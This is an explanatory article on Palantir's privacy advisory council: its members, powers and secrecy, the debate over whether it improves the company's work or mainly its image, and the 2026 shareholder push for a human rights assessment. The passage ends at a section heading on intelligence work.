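# Palantir's Council of Advisors on Privacy and Civil Liberties

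## What the council is, what it may do and who has sat on it

The Palantir Council of Advisors on Privacy and Civil Liberties (PCAP) is a group of outside experts who advise Palantir Technologies, an American software company, on how its products and its work for customers affect privacy and civil liberties. Palantir announced the council in November 2012. The publicly named members are mostly law professors. The company is free to reject their advice. People disagree about whether the advice improves Palantir's work or mainly improves its image. The disagreement is hard to settle because little about the council is public, and it is not publicly known who sits on it now or whether it still meets.

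### What Palantir sells, and why it wanted advisers

Palantir's software brings an organisation's scattered data together and makes it searchable. Peter Thiel, Alex Karp, Joe Lonsdale, Stephen Cohen and Nathan Gettings founded the company in 2003, and In-Q-Tel, the venture capital branch of the CIA, was an early investor. Palantir had revenue of $4.48 billion in 2025 and has 4,429 staff, according to Wikipedia's *Palantir Technologies*. Its customers include US federal agencies, state and local governments, international organisations and private companies. *All Roads Lead to Palantir* (2020), by the campaign group Privacy International, reviews the company's dealings in Britain with the National Health Service, the police, the Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office.

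Palantir's two main platforms are Gotham, built for intelligence, police and military users, and Foundry, which is for general use. A newer platform, AIP, connects AI models to a customer's data. *How Peter Thiel's Palantir Helped the NSA Spy on the Whole World* (The Intercept, 2017) explains that Gotham imports structured data, such as spreadsheets, and unstructured data, such as images, into one workspace where an analyst can search, map and chart it. In a 2010 demonstration, Palantir combined equipment lot numbers, manufacturers' data and the locations of Hezbollah training camps to chart the flow of weapons through the Middle East, a method that also works on people.

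In its privacy statement, Palantir (2025) describes itself as solely a "data processor" for the personal data its customers handle on its platforms. In data protection law, a processor works on the instructions of a "controller", which decides what the data is for. So the customer chooses which records to load and whom to look for, while Palantir chooses its customers, what the software makes easy and what it logs. An adviser to Palantir can hope to influence only Palantir's choices.

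Thiel told Forbes in 2013 that the company's mission was to "reduce terrorism while preserving civil liberties". In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) said that when the company began, most people assumed security had to come at the expense of privacy, and that its founders rejected this assumption. Palantir therefore has to work out what preserving civil liberties requires of each product, and its stated reason for wanting outside help was that the law often left this unclear. Its announcement of the council referred to the "often ill-defined legal, political, technological, and ethical frameworks" that sometimes govern what its customers do.

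### From early contacts to the 2022 leaflets

Palantir consulted outsiders before it had a council. Lonsdale, who left the company years ago but kept shares in it, writes in a blog post that Palantir "reached out to experts across the board" early on and built a civil liberties group to help customers protect data and use it lawfully. He gives no names or dates. This group may be the company's own privacy engineering team, which is separate from the council, or a forerunner of the council. He also says Palantir decided in the same period that its software would keep audit trails that nobody could delete, so that senior officials could check what their analysts had done.

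Palantir formalized the outside advice it received when it announced the council in November 2012. It wrote in the announcement that convening the council had already provided "invaluable guidance", which suggests that the advisers had been at work for some time before then. In 2014 the company added experts from Europe and elsewhere outside the United States to the council.

After that, little information about the council appeared in public. Palantir's blog on privacy and civil liberties disappeared at some point after the council formed, and The Intercept found little detail about the council even in archived copies. In January 2017, more than 60 people protested outside Palantir's headquarters over its possible role in deportations and in a registry of Muslims. The Christian Science Monitor, reporting the protest in *Trump stirs apolitical Silicon Valley*, noted that it was unclear whether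 the council was active. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor and council member, told the paper by email that it was and that it met four times a year.

That email gives the only known figure for how often the council meets. Four meetings a year would be enough to discuss selected products and customers, but hardly enough to follow a company of Palantir's size from week to week. Members may also have had contact with the company between meetings. An undated biography of Courtney Bowman, who leads the privacy engineering team, describes the team as "actively" engaging with members of Palantir's "esteemed advisory council" (*Courtney Bowman*, on the website of the think tank ITIF).

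Palantir's latest known description of the council comes from two privacy leaflets that it issued in 2022 and still has on its website. In the longer one, Palantir (2022) calls the council "an independent advisory body" of leading experts in privacy law, policy and ethics, who help the company understand privacy issues through regular interactions. In the shorter one, it repeats the description but doesn't mention the interactions. Both are sales documents, in which the council appears at the end of a list of product features such as access permissions and audit logs.

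Palantir does not explain in the leaflets what makes the council independent. The professors among its members are independent in that they earn their living at universities and do not report to Palantir's management. The council's executive director, Bryan Cunningham, is less so, because he is also a senior counsel and adviser to the company.

### What the council may do

Palantir said in the 2012 announcement that the council is "advisory only" and that any decision the company makes after consulting it is "entirely our own". The members' task is to discuss how new products affect privacy and civil liberties and to suggest ways to reduce any harm.

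Omer Tene, a privacy scholar and former member, told The Intercept in 2017 that members heard about Palantir's work for clients and about products it was about to launch. Their role, he said, was "to opine as to the way they should be set up or delivered" to minimize privacy and civil liberties concerns. If a police force wanted to load ten years of traffic stops into Gotham, for example, an adviser could propose that only certain officers may search the records, that each search require a written reason, or that old entries be deleted. Palantir's software has controls of all these kinds. Tene did not mention advising on whether a client should have the software at all, though the published rules don't prohibit members from raising that question.

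Members sign a confidentiality agreement that is not public, but Palantir described its terms in 2012. Members "will be free to discuss anything that they learn in working with us", except information that Palantir clearly designates as proprietary or otherwise confidential. The company added that this was an exception it had "rarely found necessary".

The written terms are fairly generous in that members may speak unless Palantir requires confidentiality, but that decision is Palantir's alone. The company mentioned no limit on what it may designate as confidential and no way for a member to contest a designation. For government work, the choice may not be Palantir's, since its customers impose their own secrecy. Karp said in 2012 that nondisclosure contracts prevented him from discussing such work, and Palantir cited contract restrictions again in 2026 when it declined to give the Electronic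 Frontier Foundation more detail. The assurance about rare use dates from the council's first year, and nobody outside can check how often the company has used the exception since. When journalists approached members in 2017, most either did not reply or cited the agreement.

The 2012 terms rule out a veto. Several other powers would be compatible with a purely advisory role, and no known document gives the council any of them:

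- A right to information. Tene spoke of hearing about clients and products, which leaves it to Palantir to choose what the members hear. There is no sign that they can demand to see a contract, or that the company must tell them when it takes on a sensitive customer. It is also unknown whether any of them hold the security clearances that some of this work would require.
- Staff of its own. The only officer anyone has named is Cunningham.
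- Publication. No report, minutes or recommendation by the council has come to light. The freedom to talk that Palantir described belongs to members one by one, and is a different thing from a right of the whole body to put its advice on record.
- A say in appointments. Palantir set the council up, and presumably chooses who joins it. How long members serve, and whether the company can drop one whose advice it dislikes, is not public.

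It is also not public whether Palantir pays the members, though the company could easily disclose this. Payment could affect how freely they speak.

The council is easy to confuse with Palantir's board of directors and the Palantir Federal Advisory Board. The board of directors has legal authority over the company and its management, which the council lacks. The Federal Advisory Board, which Palantir announced in March 2022, consists of former senior officials and military officers, including a former secretary of the Air Force and a former head of US Special Operations Command. When Palantir added four members in October 2022, it described their job as advising its US government business.

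### Who has sat on it

The Intercept described the council as a committee of academics and consultants. Six people have been linked to it, on evidence that varies widely in quality. The list is certainly incomplete because it includes at most one of the international members who joined from 2014 onward.

- Bryan Cunningham, executive director. Cunningham is a national security and privacy lawyer, a former CIA officer and a former deputy legal adviser to Condoleezza Rice when Rice was national security adviser. Bitzionis (2024), in *Former White House Lawyer Joins Plurilock Advisory Council*, counts him among Palantir's first 20 staff and gives his role on the council as current in July 2024. A company that hired him gave it as current again in January 2025. When he took it up is not documented. Lawfare's biography, *Bryan Cunningham*, credits him with having created, and still directing,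 a privacy advisory committee for an unnamed "multi-billion dollar company", which is very probably this one.
- Chris Hoofnagle, member in January 2017 and apparently for some years after. Hoofnagle teaches cybersecurity and tort law at the University of California, Berkeley, and once worked as an attorney at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a group that has used public records requests to investigate Palantir's government work. Two undated biographies, from Stanford Law School's *Responsible Quantum Technology Conference* and Cambridge University Press' *Chris Jay Hoofnagle*, have him serving on "boards" for Palantir and another company. The first calls his book on quantum technology new, so it dates from about 2022 or later. The word "boards" is misleading, and The Org's profile, *Chris Hoofnagle*, makes clear that the post is an advisory one concerned with privacy and civil liberties.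 His first year on the council is unknown.
- Omer Tene, a former member by February 2017. The Intercept identified Tene as a Stanford privacy scholar. Neither the year he joined nor the year he left is known.
- Daniel Solove, years unknown. Solove is a professor at George Washington University Law School who writes on privacy law. Press accounts have named him as a member. LittleSis, a public database of links between influential people and organisations, lists a position at Palantir for him without a title or dates.
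- Jeffrey Rosen, unconfirmed. Rosen is a legal scholar who has written on privacy and the US constitution. The only evidence is a LittleSis entry that connects him, like Solove, to Palantir, and it gives no role. A lecture or a piece of consulting could lie behind such a link as easily as a seat on the council.
- Nico van Eijk, unconfirmed. Van Eijk was professor of information law in Amsterdam and then left to chair the committee that reviews the Dutch intelligence services, as his former institute announced in *Nico van Eijk benoemd tot voorzitter Commissie van Toezicht*. The institute did not mention Palantir. The claim that he once sat on the company's privacy board comes from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, a newsletter that publishes machine-written summaries, in this case of a Dutch author's work. A European specialist in information law would fit the expansion of 2014, but a chatbot's paraphrase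 is weak support for a statement about a man who went on to supervise spies.

That leaves three people whose membership is supported by their own statements or by other organisations' public descriptions of their role, and a fourth, Solove, whose membership is probable. Complete dates are not available for any of them. All six people on the list are lawyers or legal scholars. It includes no engineers and nobody from a community that police or immigration officers watch with Palantir's software, though the members whose names are missing may have different backgrounds.

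### Whether it still meets in 2026

The council's present status cannot be confirmed. The latest dated evidence of the council is a January 2025 press release from Liberty Defense, a maker of security scanners, which Wilmington Apple printed as *Wilmington’s Liberty Defense Announces Bryan Cunningham As Its Next President*. In it, the company described Cunningham as also being, at that time, executive director of the outside group that advises Palantir on privacy. This is good evidence that he still held the title, but it comes from his new employer and gives no information about meetings. The latest dated statement that the council meets is Hoofnagle's from January 2017, unless one counts the 2022 leaflet's mention of "regular interactions".

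Later biographies are inconsistent about mentioning the council. SecurityInfoWatch's *Bryan Cunningham*, which must postdate his move to Liberty Defense, still lists his council post. The Wilson Center's *Bryan Cunningham* also places him at Liberty Defense but lists no role at Palantir. Bowman's older ITIF biography includes the line about the esteemed advisory council, while RegHorizon's *Courtney Bowman*, which gives his newer title of global director, refers only generally to the privacy advocacy world. People trim their biographies for many reasons, so these omissions would not mean much alone.

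The letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation of 6 March 2026 carries more weight. The foundation, a critic of Palantir, had asked how the company's approach to human rights worked in practice, and Bowman defended that approach over eight pages. He described how Palantir assesses risks when it takes on a customer, designs a use of its software or makes a product decision. He listed the outsiders his team meets, including investors, human rights organisations and the media, and counted more than 15 long discussions with such people in 2026 alone. He did not mention the council, although an independent group of privacy experts would have been an obvious addition to that list. The omission could mean that the council has lapsed, or that it meets every quarter but plays no part in how the company handles human rights complaints.

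In the 2022 leaflets, Palantir refers readers to a page about its advisers. No list of members dated 2026 has been found, nor has any announcement that the council has closed.

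## The case that outside advice improves Palantir's work

Police forces, armies and intelligence services already hold huge amounts of personal data, and they will search it with Palantir's software or someone else's. How well that software protects privacy depends partly on how engineers design it and set it up for each customer. Experts who hear about a product or a customer before launch can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. An expert who refuses on principle to advise Palantir protects nobody, because the agency will buy software anyway and may end up with weaker safeguards.

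That is the strongest case for the council. Nobody has published all of it in one place, but Palantir's executives and the two council members who have spoken about their work, Omer Tene and Chris Hoofnagle, have made parts of it.

### Would governments do it anyway?

Palantir's founders call surveillance inevitable, but they also argue that better analysis reduces it. Lev-Ram (2016), in *Palantir Connects the Dots With Big Data*, quotes Peter Thiel as saying that the US government was collecting more data in the war on terrorism than it could analyse. If Palantir helped officials make sense of the data, Thiel said, "they could end indiscriminate surveillance". Alex Karp added that the company's work keeps societies from "hitting the button against all civil liberties". He presumably fears that voters would accept almost anything after a bad enough attack. Joe Lonsdale writes that the big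 systems Washington contractors built before Palantir failed both to protect personal data and to catch suspects.

Palantir has since made this a general principle. In its March 2026 letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, it quoted its human rights policy, which states that protecting rights "requires engagement" with institutions whose tasks are in tension with some of those rights.

The premise is only partly right. Western agencies collected the data without Palantir's help, but they could not easily have analysed it as well. British intelligence officials who saw a Palantir demonstration in 2008 reported that matching the software in-house would take "an enormous effort", according to documents that The Intercept published. A British team later reviewed 14 systems before choosing Palantir, so the agency had alternatives, but its reviewers evidently thought them worse. It is hard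 to say whether a worse tool would have been better for privacy. It might have limited what analysts could do, or it might have led them to collect data on more people because they could not narrow the search. Thiel assumes the latter, but he named no agency that collected less after buying the software.

Alec Ross, a former State Department adviser whom Lev-Ram quotes, wrote that even if Palantir could perhaps be trusted to avoid "dodgy projects", it would not have a monopoly on such capabilities. Ross meant this as a warning, but it also helps the case for engagement, because Palantir achieves less by refusing a contract if a less careful company takes it.

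### How advice would reach a product

The council can only advise, so Palantir's staff and management must act on its advice for anything to change. Palantir presents a new product or customer engagement, and the members comment. Palantir's privacy engineering team turns the comments into software features or conditions on use, and management then decides whether to adopt them.

Tene's 2017 account covers the presentation and the comments, which came shortly before launch. At that stage a company can still change a default setting, hide a field or add a condition to a contract, but it is much less likely to rebuild or drop the product. A biography of Courtney Bowman, the team's leader, on a University of Haifa website says the team and the council members explore privacy challenges "on the horizon", which suggests that some conversations started earlier. Neither source gives an example of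 advice from the meeting that changed the software.

Tene was also guarded when The Intercept asked about Palantir's work for the American and British signals intelligence agencies. He said he was unaware of the specific projects in question and was not permitted to say whether intelligence work had ever caused tension with the council. It is therefore unknown whether members heard about the customers for whom their advice would have mattered most.

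Hoofnagle was warmer, writing to The Christian Science Monitor in January 2017 that "the Palantir people are devoted and hardworking, and they care about civil liberties." He called his experience "rewarding". His opinion deserves some weight because he had once worked for the Electronic Privacy Information Center and had met Palantir's staff repeatedly. Engineers who care about civil liberties are also more likely to act on advice about them. But he was describing people's motives, and he gave no example of advice that Palantir had taken.

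Timing is a further difficulty. Lev-Ram reported that commercial contracts typically ran for five to ten years, during which Palantir employees stationed with the customer could keep adding new kinds of data and applying the software to new problems. An adviser who approves a modest system at launch may not recognise it three years later. Palantir does have a process that could catch this. Writing to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, Palantir (2025) listed four ways in which it reduces risks to human rights:

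- building privacy protections into its products
- assessing customers before work begins
- reviewing new uses of its products
- responding to concerns about how others use them

It would be natural to consult the council when assessing customers and reviewing new uses, but Palantir did not mention the council in that letter.

### What advice could change: a telephone company's records

In a 2022 leaflet, Palantir describes a large European telecommunications company that needed to use personal data in customer support. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required the company to limit this use to what was necessary and proportionate. The company used Palantir's software to mask the sensitive data, and staff could reveal an item only when they had a demonstrated need for it.

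Suppose a subscriber calls about an unpaid bill and a support agent opens the record. This case illustrates the safeguards a privacy adviser would discuss. In a white paper on privacy and governance, Palantir (2024) explains how each one works.

1. Access permissions determine what the agent can open at all. The telephone company's administrators can mark data as sensitive down to a single cell in a table, and the marking stays with the data when somebody copies or transforms it. An agent in billing might have access to payment records but not to call histories.
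2. The bank account number appears as a meaningless string of characters, because the software has encrypted it. The agent can deal with many calls without ever seeing the real number.
3. If the agent does need the number, the software can ask for a reason before it decrypts it. Palantir calls these prompts Checkpoints. Administrators choose which actions trigger one and whether the user ticks a box or types an explanation.
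4. The software adds an entry to the audit log with the agent's user ID, the time and the stated reason.

Palantir says that users of this system decrypt data several thousand times a day, giving a purpose each time.

An adviser could usefully argue about almost all of these settings. For example, users soon tick a box by reflex, while typing a reason takes longer but gives an auditor something to compare with the record of the call. But the adviser's influence is indirect, because the customer's administrators configure the prompts. Palantir can choose the defaults, recommend stricter settings and perhaps write some of them into a contract.

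The audit log is useful mainly for catching individual employees who misuse data. It could show that an agent who took 30 calls on Tuesday decrypted 200 account numbers, or that someone repeatedly opened the record of a subscriber who had not called. Palantir designs the log so that users can add entries but not alter old ones, which makes it hard for a dishonest employee to hide misuse afterwards. The log cannot show whether a typed reason was true, or what the agent did with a number after copying it onto paper.

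Somebody also has to read the logs. Several thousand entries a day are too many to check by hand, so review depends on the customer choosing to take samples or set up automatic alerts. Palantir says that customers usually send the logs to their own security monitoring systems and that only people with the right security qualifications should see them. According to the 2022 leaflet, outside regulators can use the logs too, but this requires a regulator with the power and the interest to ask for them.

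Karp said on CNBC in June 2025 that if someone wanted to use the "deep state" for unlawful surveillance, "the last platform on the world you would pick is Palantir" (The Intercept, 2025). The audit log gives some support to this claim when a rogue official is hiding a search from superiors. It gives much less protection if the superiors ordered the search, because they also read the log.

The council probably does not deserve credit for these safeguards. According to Lonsdale, Palantir settled on audit trails in its early years, before the council existed, though it was already consulting outside experts. In the telephone company's case, the pressure came from the law. The council is more likely to have contributed to Palantir's preparation for the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016. Palantir said in its March 2026 letter that it was building for the regulation's central principles well before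 2016, and the council gained European members in 2014, so the dates would allow a contribution. But Palantir credits its own convictions for that work, and for its later decision to build principles from the law of war into its defence software without any customer requiring it.

### Work that Palantir says it refused

An adviser might also persuade Palantir to turn a customer away. Palantir told the Electronic Frontier Foundation in 2026 that it "regularly" turns down work that does not fit its values. It gave no examples, though a few have become public elsewhere.

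The clearest example concerns tobacco. Karp told Lev-Ram that Palantir had refused to let a tobacco company use its tools, for fear that the company would use the data to find vulnerable communities to sell cigarettes to. The refusal later seems to have become a rule. In *Palantir has no place at Berkeley* (The Guardian, 2019), Marisa Franco, a co-founder of the Latino organising network Mijente, cited Bowman as saying that tobacco companies may not use Palantir. Her point was that Palantir refused tobacco companies but still served the agencies that arrest and deport immigrants. The case does show that Palantir will consider what a customer might do to third parties and give up revenue as a result. But no account of the refusal mentions the council, and since Karp gave no date, it may have happened before 2012.

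Palantir's other refusals probably cost it less. *Palantir waves the flag and embraces its U.S. government roots* (2020), in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that the company ruled out working with Beijing in the papers for its 2020 stock market listing, citing privacy and civil liberties. A company that depended on American military and intelligence customers could hardly have sold to China without losing them. Gizmodo quoted Karp as writing at the time of the listing that Palantir had "repeatedly turned down opportunities to sell, collect, or mine data". He was contrasting Palantir with companies that make money from their users' data, so this was mostly a choice of business model. Palantir's customers still mine data with its software.

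In January 2017 Palantir told The Christian Science Monitor that its chief executive and its chairman had both said it would not take part in "any kind of Muslim registry". Donald Trump's team was denying that it planned one, so the project was hypothetical. Still, the promise was specific and public, so breaking it would be embarrassing. Hoofnagle also spoke to the newspaper for the article, but the article did not report either him or the company linking the promise to the council.

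No product change or refusal can be traced to the council on the public record. This is partly to be expected, because members sign confidentiality agreements and a good suggestion ends up as an uncredited option in a settings menu. But Palantir has had reason to offer an example. In the 2022 leaflet, it asserts that "engaging privacy experts leads to better technical solutions" and then introduces the council, without naming a solution that the council improved. Palantir described the telephone company's system without identifying the customer, and it could have described a piece of advice in the same way.

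### Whether the privacy engineering team can carry the advice

Because the council meets only four times a year, it needs Palantir's privacy engineering team to follow up, so its influence can be no greater than the team's. Mathews's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (2026) says the team includes engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. They build privacy features and helped set up an ethics hotline where employees can report work they think crosses a line. Some also work directly with customers. Lawfare's biography *John Grant* says that Grant, a former Senate adviser who became a civil liberties engineer at Palantir, has helped customers around the world develop data protection practices that use the software's safeguards.

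These are the right people to turn a law professor's objection into a working control. It is unclear how many of them there are and whether they can win an argument with colleagues who want to close a sale. Talking Rights, a human rights blog based at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, accused Karp of "drastically under-staffing" the company's civil rights division in *The Case of Palantir* (2025). The article gives no figures or source and argues throughout for replacing Palantir with state-owned software, so the accusation is unconfirmed. Palantir says it has spent "significant and continuing resources" on privacy, governance and security features over 20 years. That doesn't answer the accusation, because it lumps privacy together with security, which customers would demand anyway. No headcount for the team has come to light.

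There is a little evidence of dissent. NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025) reports that 13 former employees condemned that work in May 2025, and that one of them had worked on the privacy team. That person's objection shows that working on the team did not convince everyone that the safeguards made the work acceptable, but one objection made after leaving does not establish that management overruled the team.

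Bowman's position is awkward because he is the person best placed to take the council's doubts to management, but he also defends management's decisions in public. He signed the company's replies to its human rights critics in 2025 and 2026. He told a conference in Israel that Palantir sees to some degree how customers use its systems from day to day, and that this makes the company responsible for deciding whom to serve. He said those decisions are actively debated inside Palantir.

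Management is probably more open to advice about some customers than others. Karp told Mathews in March 2026 that he was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI and that technology companies should impose such limits on themselves, but he wanted "wide license" for the Defense Department. If those remarks reflect how he decides, management is more likely to listen to a council member who proposes a restriction on police software than to one who proposes the same restriction for the military.

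## The case that the council lends credibility without limiting the company

Palantir's critics argue that the company benefits from its advisers' good names whether or not it follows their advice, and this argument holds even if the advisers are sincere. A city considering Gotham for its police, for example, may be reassured that privacy professors advise the manufacturer. But the city cannot find out whether those professors ever discussed police software, what they recommended, or whether Palantir acted on their advice.

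The argument rests on the claims that members cannot speak freely, that they are not independent of Palantir, and that the company is not obliged to act on their advice or report it. The evidence is strongest for the last claim and weakest for the one about independence.

### What members can say

Palantir said in 2012 that members could discuss nearly everything they learned. In 2017 The Intercept asked current and former members for comment on an article about the company's work for American and British signals intelligence. All but one either did not reply or declined, citing the confidentiality agreement.

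The article does not say how many professors ignored the reporter's email and how many cited the agreement, which matters because the two responses suggest different reasons for not answering. A professor who ignored the email may have been busy or unwilling to appear in a hostile article about spying, whereas one who cited the agreement either believed it forbade an answer or found it a convenient excuse.

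Omer Tene, who had left the council by then, was the only person who answered, and he said he could not discuss whether intelligence work had caused tension with the council. He evidently thought the agreement still bound him. Whether advisers argued with a company about a type of customer is hardly a trade secret, and the 2012 terms let members discuss it unless Palantir had clearly marked it as confidential. Perhaps Palantir had done so, or had tightened the terms since 2012, or Tene was more cautious than he needed to be. In each case, the public learned less than Palantir had promised.

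Members do make some public comments. A month earlier, Chris Hoofnagle had told The Christian Science Monitor how often the council met, and had praised Palantir's staff. But praise seldom needs details, and Palantir can easily dismiss criticism that lacks them. An agreement that restricts details will therefore tend to allow more praise than criticism, even if nobody at Palantir intends that.

Palantir was no more forthcoming than its advisers. When The Intercept asked company spokesman Matt Long about Palantir's privacy blog, which had disappeared, he told the reporter to contact the media team at the same email address the reporter had just used to reach him. Palantir did not respond to further requests.

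Palantir could publish a current list of the council's members, the number of meetings last year, and a count of the recommendations it accepted and rejected without identifying a customer. Advisers may have to accept confidentiality to see unreleased products and customers' plans, since no company would show these to outsiders who could publish them the next day, and advisers who hear only what is already public can't change much. That is a good reason to keep products and customers secret, but it doesn't justify withholding the membership list or the counts.

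### Sponsorship and independence

The argument about independence became public through the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, an annual meeting where several hundred experts discuss one another's research. According to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Dropped by Berkeley Privacy Conference After Complaints* (2019), Palantir had sponsored the conference since 2011, the year before the company announced its council.

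The law schools of the University of California, Berkeley, and George Washington University organise the conference. Hoofnagle, one of the organisers in 2019, was probably still on the council, and Daniel Solove of George Washington was probably a member at some point. Critics objected that people who ran a leading privacy conference were also advising one of its sponsors.

In the days before the 2019 meeting, the Latino organising network Mijente wrote to the organisers asking them to drop Palantir as a sponsor. Hundreds of scholars, authors and activists signed the letter, including the Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd. The signatories acknowledged that the conference's policy gave sponsors no influence over the programme. But in the text Mijente published, they objected that sponsorship still "helps the company polish its image" and so undermines efforts to resist the surveillance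 of migrants.

The letter did not mention the council, but the same reasoning applies to it. A professor can give Palantir honest and critical advice in private while the company uses the professor's reputation in public. Palantir did something close to this in its 2022 leaflets, which advertised a council of leading experts without naming any of them or describing their advice.

The organisers ended the sponsorship within a week of the conference. Hoofnagle told Bloomberg that attendees had voiced serious opposition to the connection with Palantir. He said a demonstration against the company had played no part in the decision, and that the protesters had declined his invitation to attend. In a letter to participants, the organisers praised Palantir for not interfering with the conference's content but suggested that its very presence had become a problem. Google and Microsoft were also sponsors,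 so the objection was to Palantir in particular, not to corporate money in general. Scholars had also protested in 2018, when Palantir sponsored the Amsterdam Privacy Conference.

If anything, the episode helps the council's defenders, who can reply that academics can advise a company and still act against its interests. Hoofnagle helped run a conference that publicly turned away the company he advised, and he seems to have stayed on the council afterwards. The episode does not show that Palantir's money bought anyone's opinion. However, the organisers had accepted Palantir's sponsorship for eight years and gave it up only when their colleagues complained, so peer pressure influenced the decision more than any adviser's judgement did.

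The conference dispute also left untouched the more basic doubts about independence, which concern who appoints, pays and can dismiss the council's members.

### What critics want instead

Palantir conceded the central fact in the third claim when it said in 2012 that all decisions would remain its own. Critics who now want to bind the company have mostly ignored the council and asked for formal human rights reviews with published results.

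The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *As Palantir’s Role in Government Grows* (2025), started from a contradiction. Palantir says that it only processes data on its customers' instructions. Yet its human rights policy endorses the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which expect companies to identify, reduce and account for the harm connected with their business. The center argued that Palantir cannot endorse those principles and also disclaim responsibility for how customers use its software. It proposed four steps:

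- Palantir would assess the risks to human rights of specific government contracts, uses and users, both before the work begins and while it continues.
- Its contracts would define which uses are allowed, and would let it terminate the contract if it detected misuse.
- It would monitor how customers actually use the software and, where possible, build in technical limits. The software might flag an attempt to use predictive analytics for racial profiling, for instance.
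- It would publish its high-risk contracts, its assessments and the steps it had taken, while respecting trade secrets and national security.

One of Palantir's shareholders made a narrower request. New York City Comptroller Mark Levine sent the *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026) on 4 February on behalf of five city pension systems with about $311 billion in assets. He wanted an outside assessor to examine Palantir's work for the Department of Homeland Security, including ICE. The independent members of Palantir's board, not its management, would commission and oversee the assessment, and the company would publish the non-proprietary findings and recommendations.

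Levine wanted the directors involved because they usually learn about risks from management, which makes it hard for them to judge management's conduct. He noted that Palantir had no lead independent director and had not disclosed who chaired the committee responsible for governance. He also pointed out that Palantir had just told shareholders its software helps prevent unconstitutional intrusion into citizens' private lives. In his view, a board that promotes the company's government work by appealing to such values has a greater duty to scrutinize that work. He cited Airbnb and Uber as precedents because both have commissioned outside assessments.

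The two proposals differ from the council on almost every point that matters to the critics:

| | The council, as far as is known | New York City Comptroller | NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Outside experts, mostly law professors | An outside assessor | Palantir, possibly with outside oversight |
| Who receives the results | Palantir | The independent directors, then the public | Palantir, then the public |
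| What it covers | Whatever Palantir presents | Work for Homeland Security, including ICE | Specific government contracts, uses and users |
| When | Four meetings a year in 2017, often before a launch | One assessment | Before and during the work |
| What the public sees | No report so far | Findings and recommendations, minus proprietary details | Contracts, assessments and remedies, minus secrets |
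| What can stop misuse | Nothing beyond persuasion | Nothing beyond persuasion and publicity | Termination clauses in contracts |

Levine's assessor would have no more power than the council to make Palantir change course. But the assessor's recommendations would be published, so shareholders and journalists could compare them with what Palantir did next. The directors' independence is also limited, because three of Palantir's founders, Karp, Cohen and Thiel, control just under half of the votes in board elections, and a director who angered them might lose their seat.

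### Palantir's objections

Levine asked for a written response. Palantir's board set out its general position on such reviews in April, in the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which tells shareholders what they will vote on at the annual meeting. The board recommended voting against two shareholder proposals. One asked for an independent report on how Palantir checks whether customers' use of its defence products contributes to abuses in conflict zones. The other asked for a published human rights impact assessment of its products and services generally.

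The board objected mainly on grounds of secrecy. Contracts make much of Palantir's government work confidential, and classification laws cover some of it, so the board said that no outside assessor could evaluate this work without making Palantir break its obligations. For some work, such as that for ICE, it said the company would often be legally unable to carry out an impact assessment. The board added that Palantir already had a robust process, which may involve its legal, compliance, privacy, security and finance staff. It also said an assessment would be costly, would tell shareholders little of use and could damage relations with customers.

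The board's objection that Palantir does not share customers' work with third parties also raises doubts about relying on the council, whose members are third parties. If the statement is literally true, they cannot have examined the most sensitive work in any detail. If they did examine some of it under their confidentiality agreements, an outside assessor could presumably sign one too.

The board's statement could be consistent with Tene's account of hearing about client work if members heard only general descriptions, or if some held security clearances. But general descriptions would also partly satisfy the critics. The NYU Stern center suggested that Palantir could publish its frameworks, governance practices and broad categories of use while protecting classified information.

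The Electronic Frontier Foundation accepted that security and confidentiality can limit what Palantir discloses, but concluded that confidentiality is "no substitute for accountability". It complained that the company's March 2026 letter left most of the foundation's questions about accountability unanswered. Palantir could have said how often it reviews its ICE contracts, who reviews them, what triggers a review and how the findings reach the board. Answering these procedural questions seems unlikely to expose an investigation.

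In that letter, Palantir gave a different reason for preferring private conversations, saying that complex topics deserve open dialogue rather than "cursory reporting that is incapable of carrying the needed nuance". The concern is fair, since published assessments can be bland and people often speak more frankly in private. But only the participants can judge whether a private conversation changed anything.

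Neither the board's response to the shareholders nor Palantir's March letter mentioned the council. This weakens the accusation that the council exists to deflect criticism, at least today. A company that valued its advisers mainly for that purpose would surely have brought them up when investors demanded independent scrutiny. Perhaps the council no longer meets, or Palantir doubts that it would impress these critics. Levine and the NYU Stern center did not mention the council either.

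### The shareholder vote

The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic congregation, filed the proposal for an impact assessment, and shareholders voted on it on 3 June 2026. The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3tn fund backs a human-rights review at Palantir* reported before the vote that Norway's sovereign wealth fund would vote for it. New York City's pension plans also supported it.

The proposal failed, with 13% of the vote. Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), which campaigned for it, calculated that if all insiders voted against it, 56% of shareholders outside the company's leadership had backed it.

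That figure is probably much too high. The group itself says the founders hold just under 50% of the voting power. If they cast half the votes, all against, then 13% support overall would mean about 26% support among the other votes. The group says it subtracted the insider holdings listed in the proxy statement. Those holdings include about 57 million shares, with ten votes each, that executives had options to buy but did not yet own. Nobody could have voted those shares, so subtracting them would make the number of remaining votes too small and the percentage in support too large.

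Support from a quarter of the other votes would still be a substantial protest, but it would fall short of the majority of outside investors that the campaigners have claimed.

The sisters filed the proposal again in October 2026, for the next annual meeting. Investor Advocates for Social Justice argues that the UN principles let a company adjust what it publishes to protect confidentiality, but do not excuse it from the assessment. Palantir still refuses. The proposal has little chance of passing while the founders oppose it, though the board could commission a review without a shareholder vote.

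## What Palantir's intelligence, immigration, policing and military work shows

If the council limits Palantir, there should be at least one project that the company changed, delayed or refused after council members heard about it. Such a project is most likely to be found among the government contracts that most worry civil liberties groups. No public source shows that Palantir told the council about any of the projects below. Apart from Omer Tene's guarded answer about intelligence work, no member is known to have commented on them. Several of the projects did change or end, though, and we can usually find out who was responsible.

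### Intelligence: searching what the NSA collects

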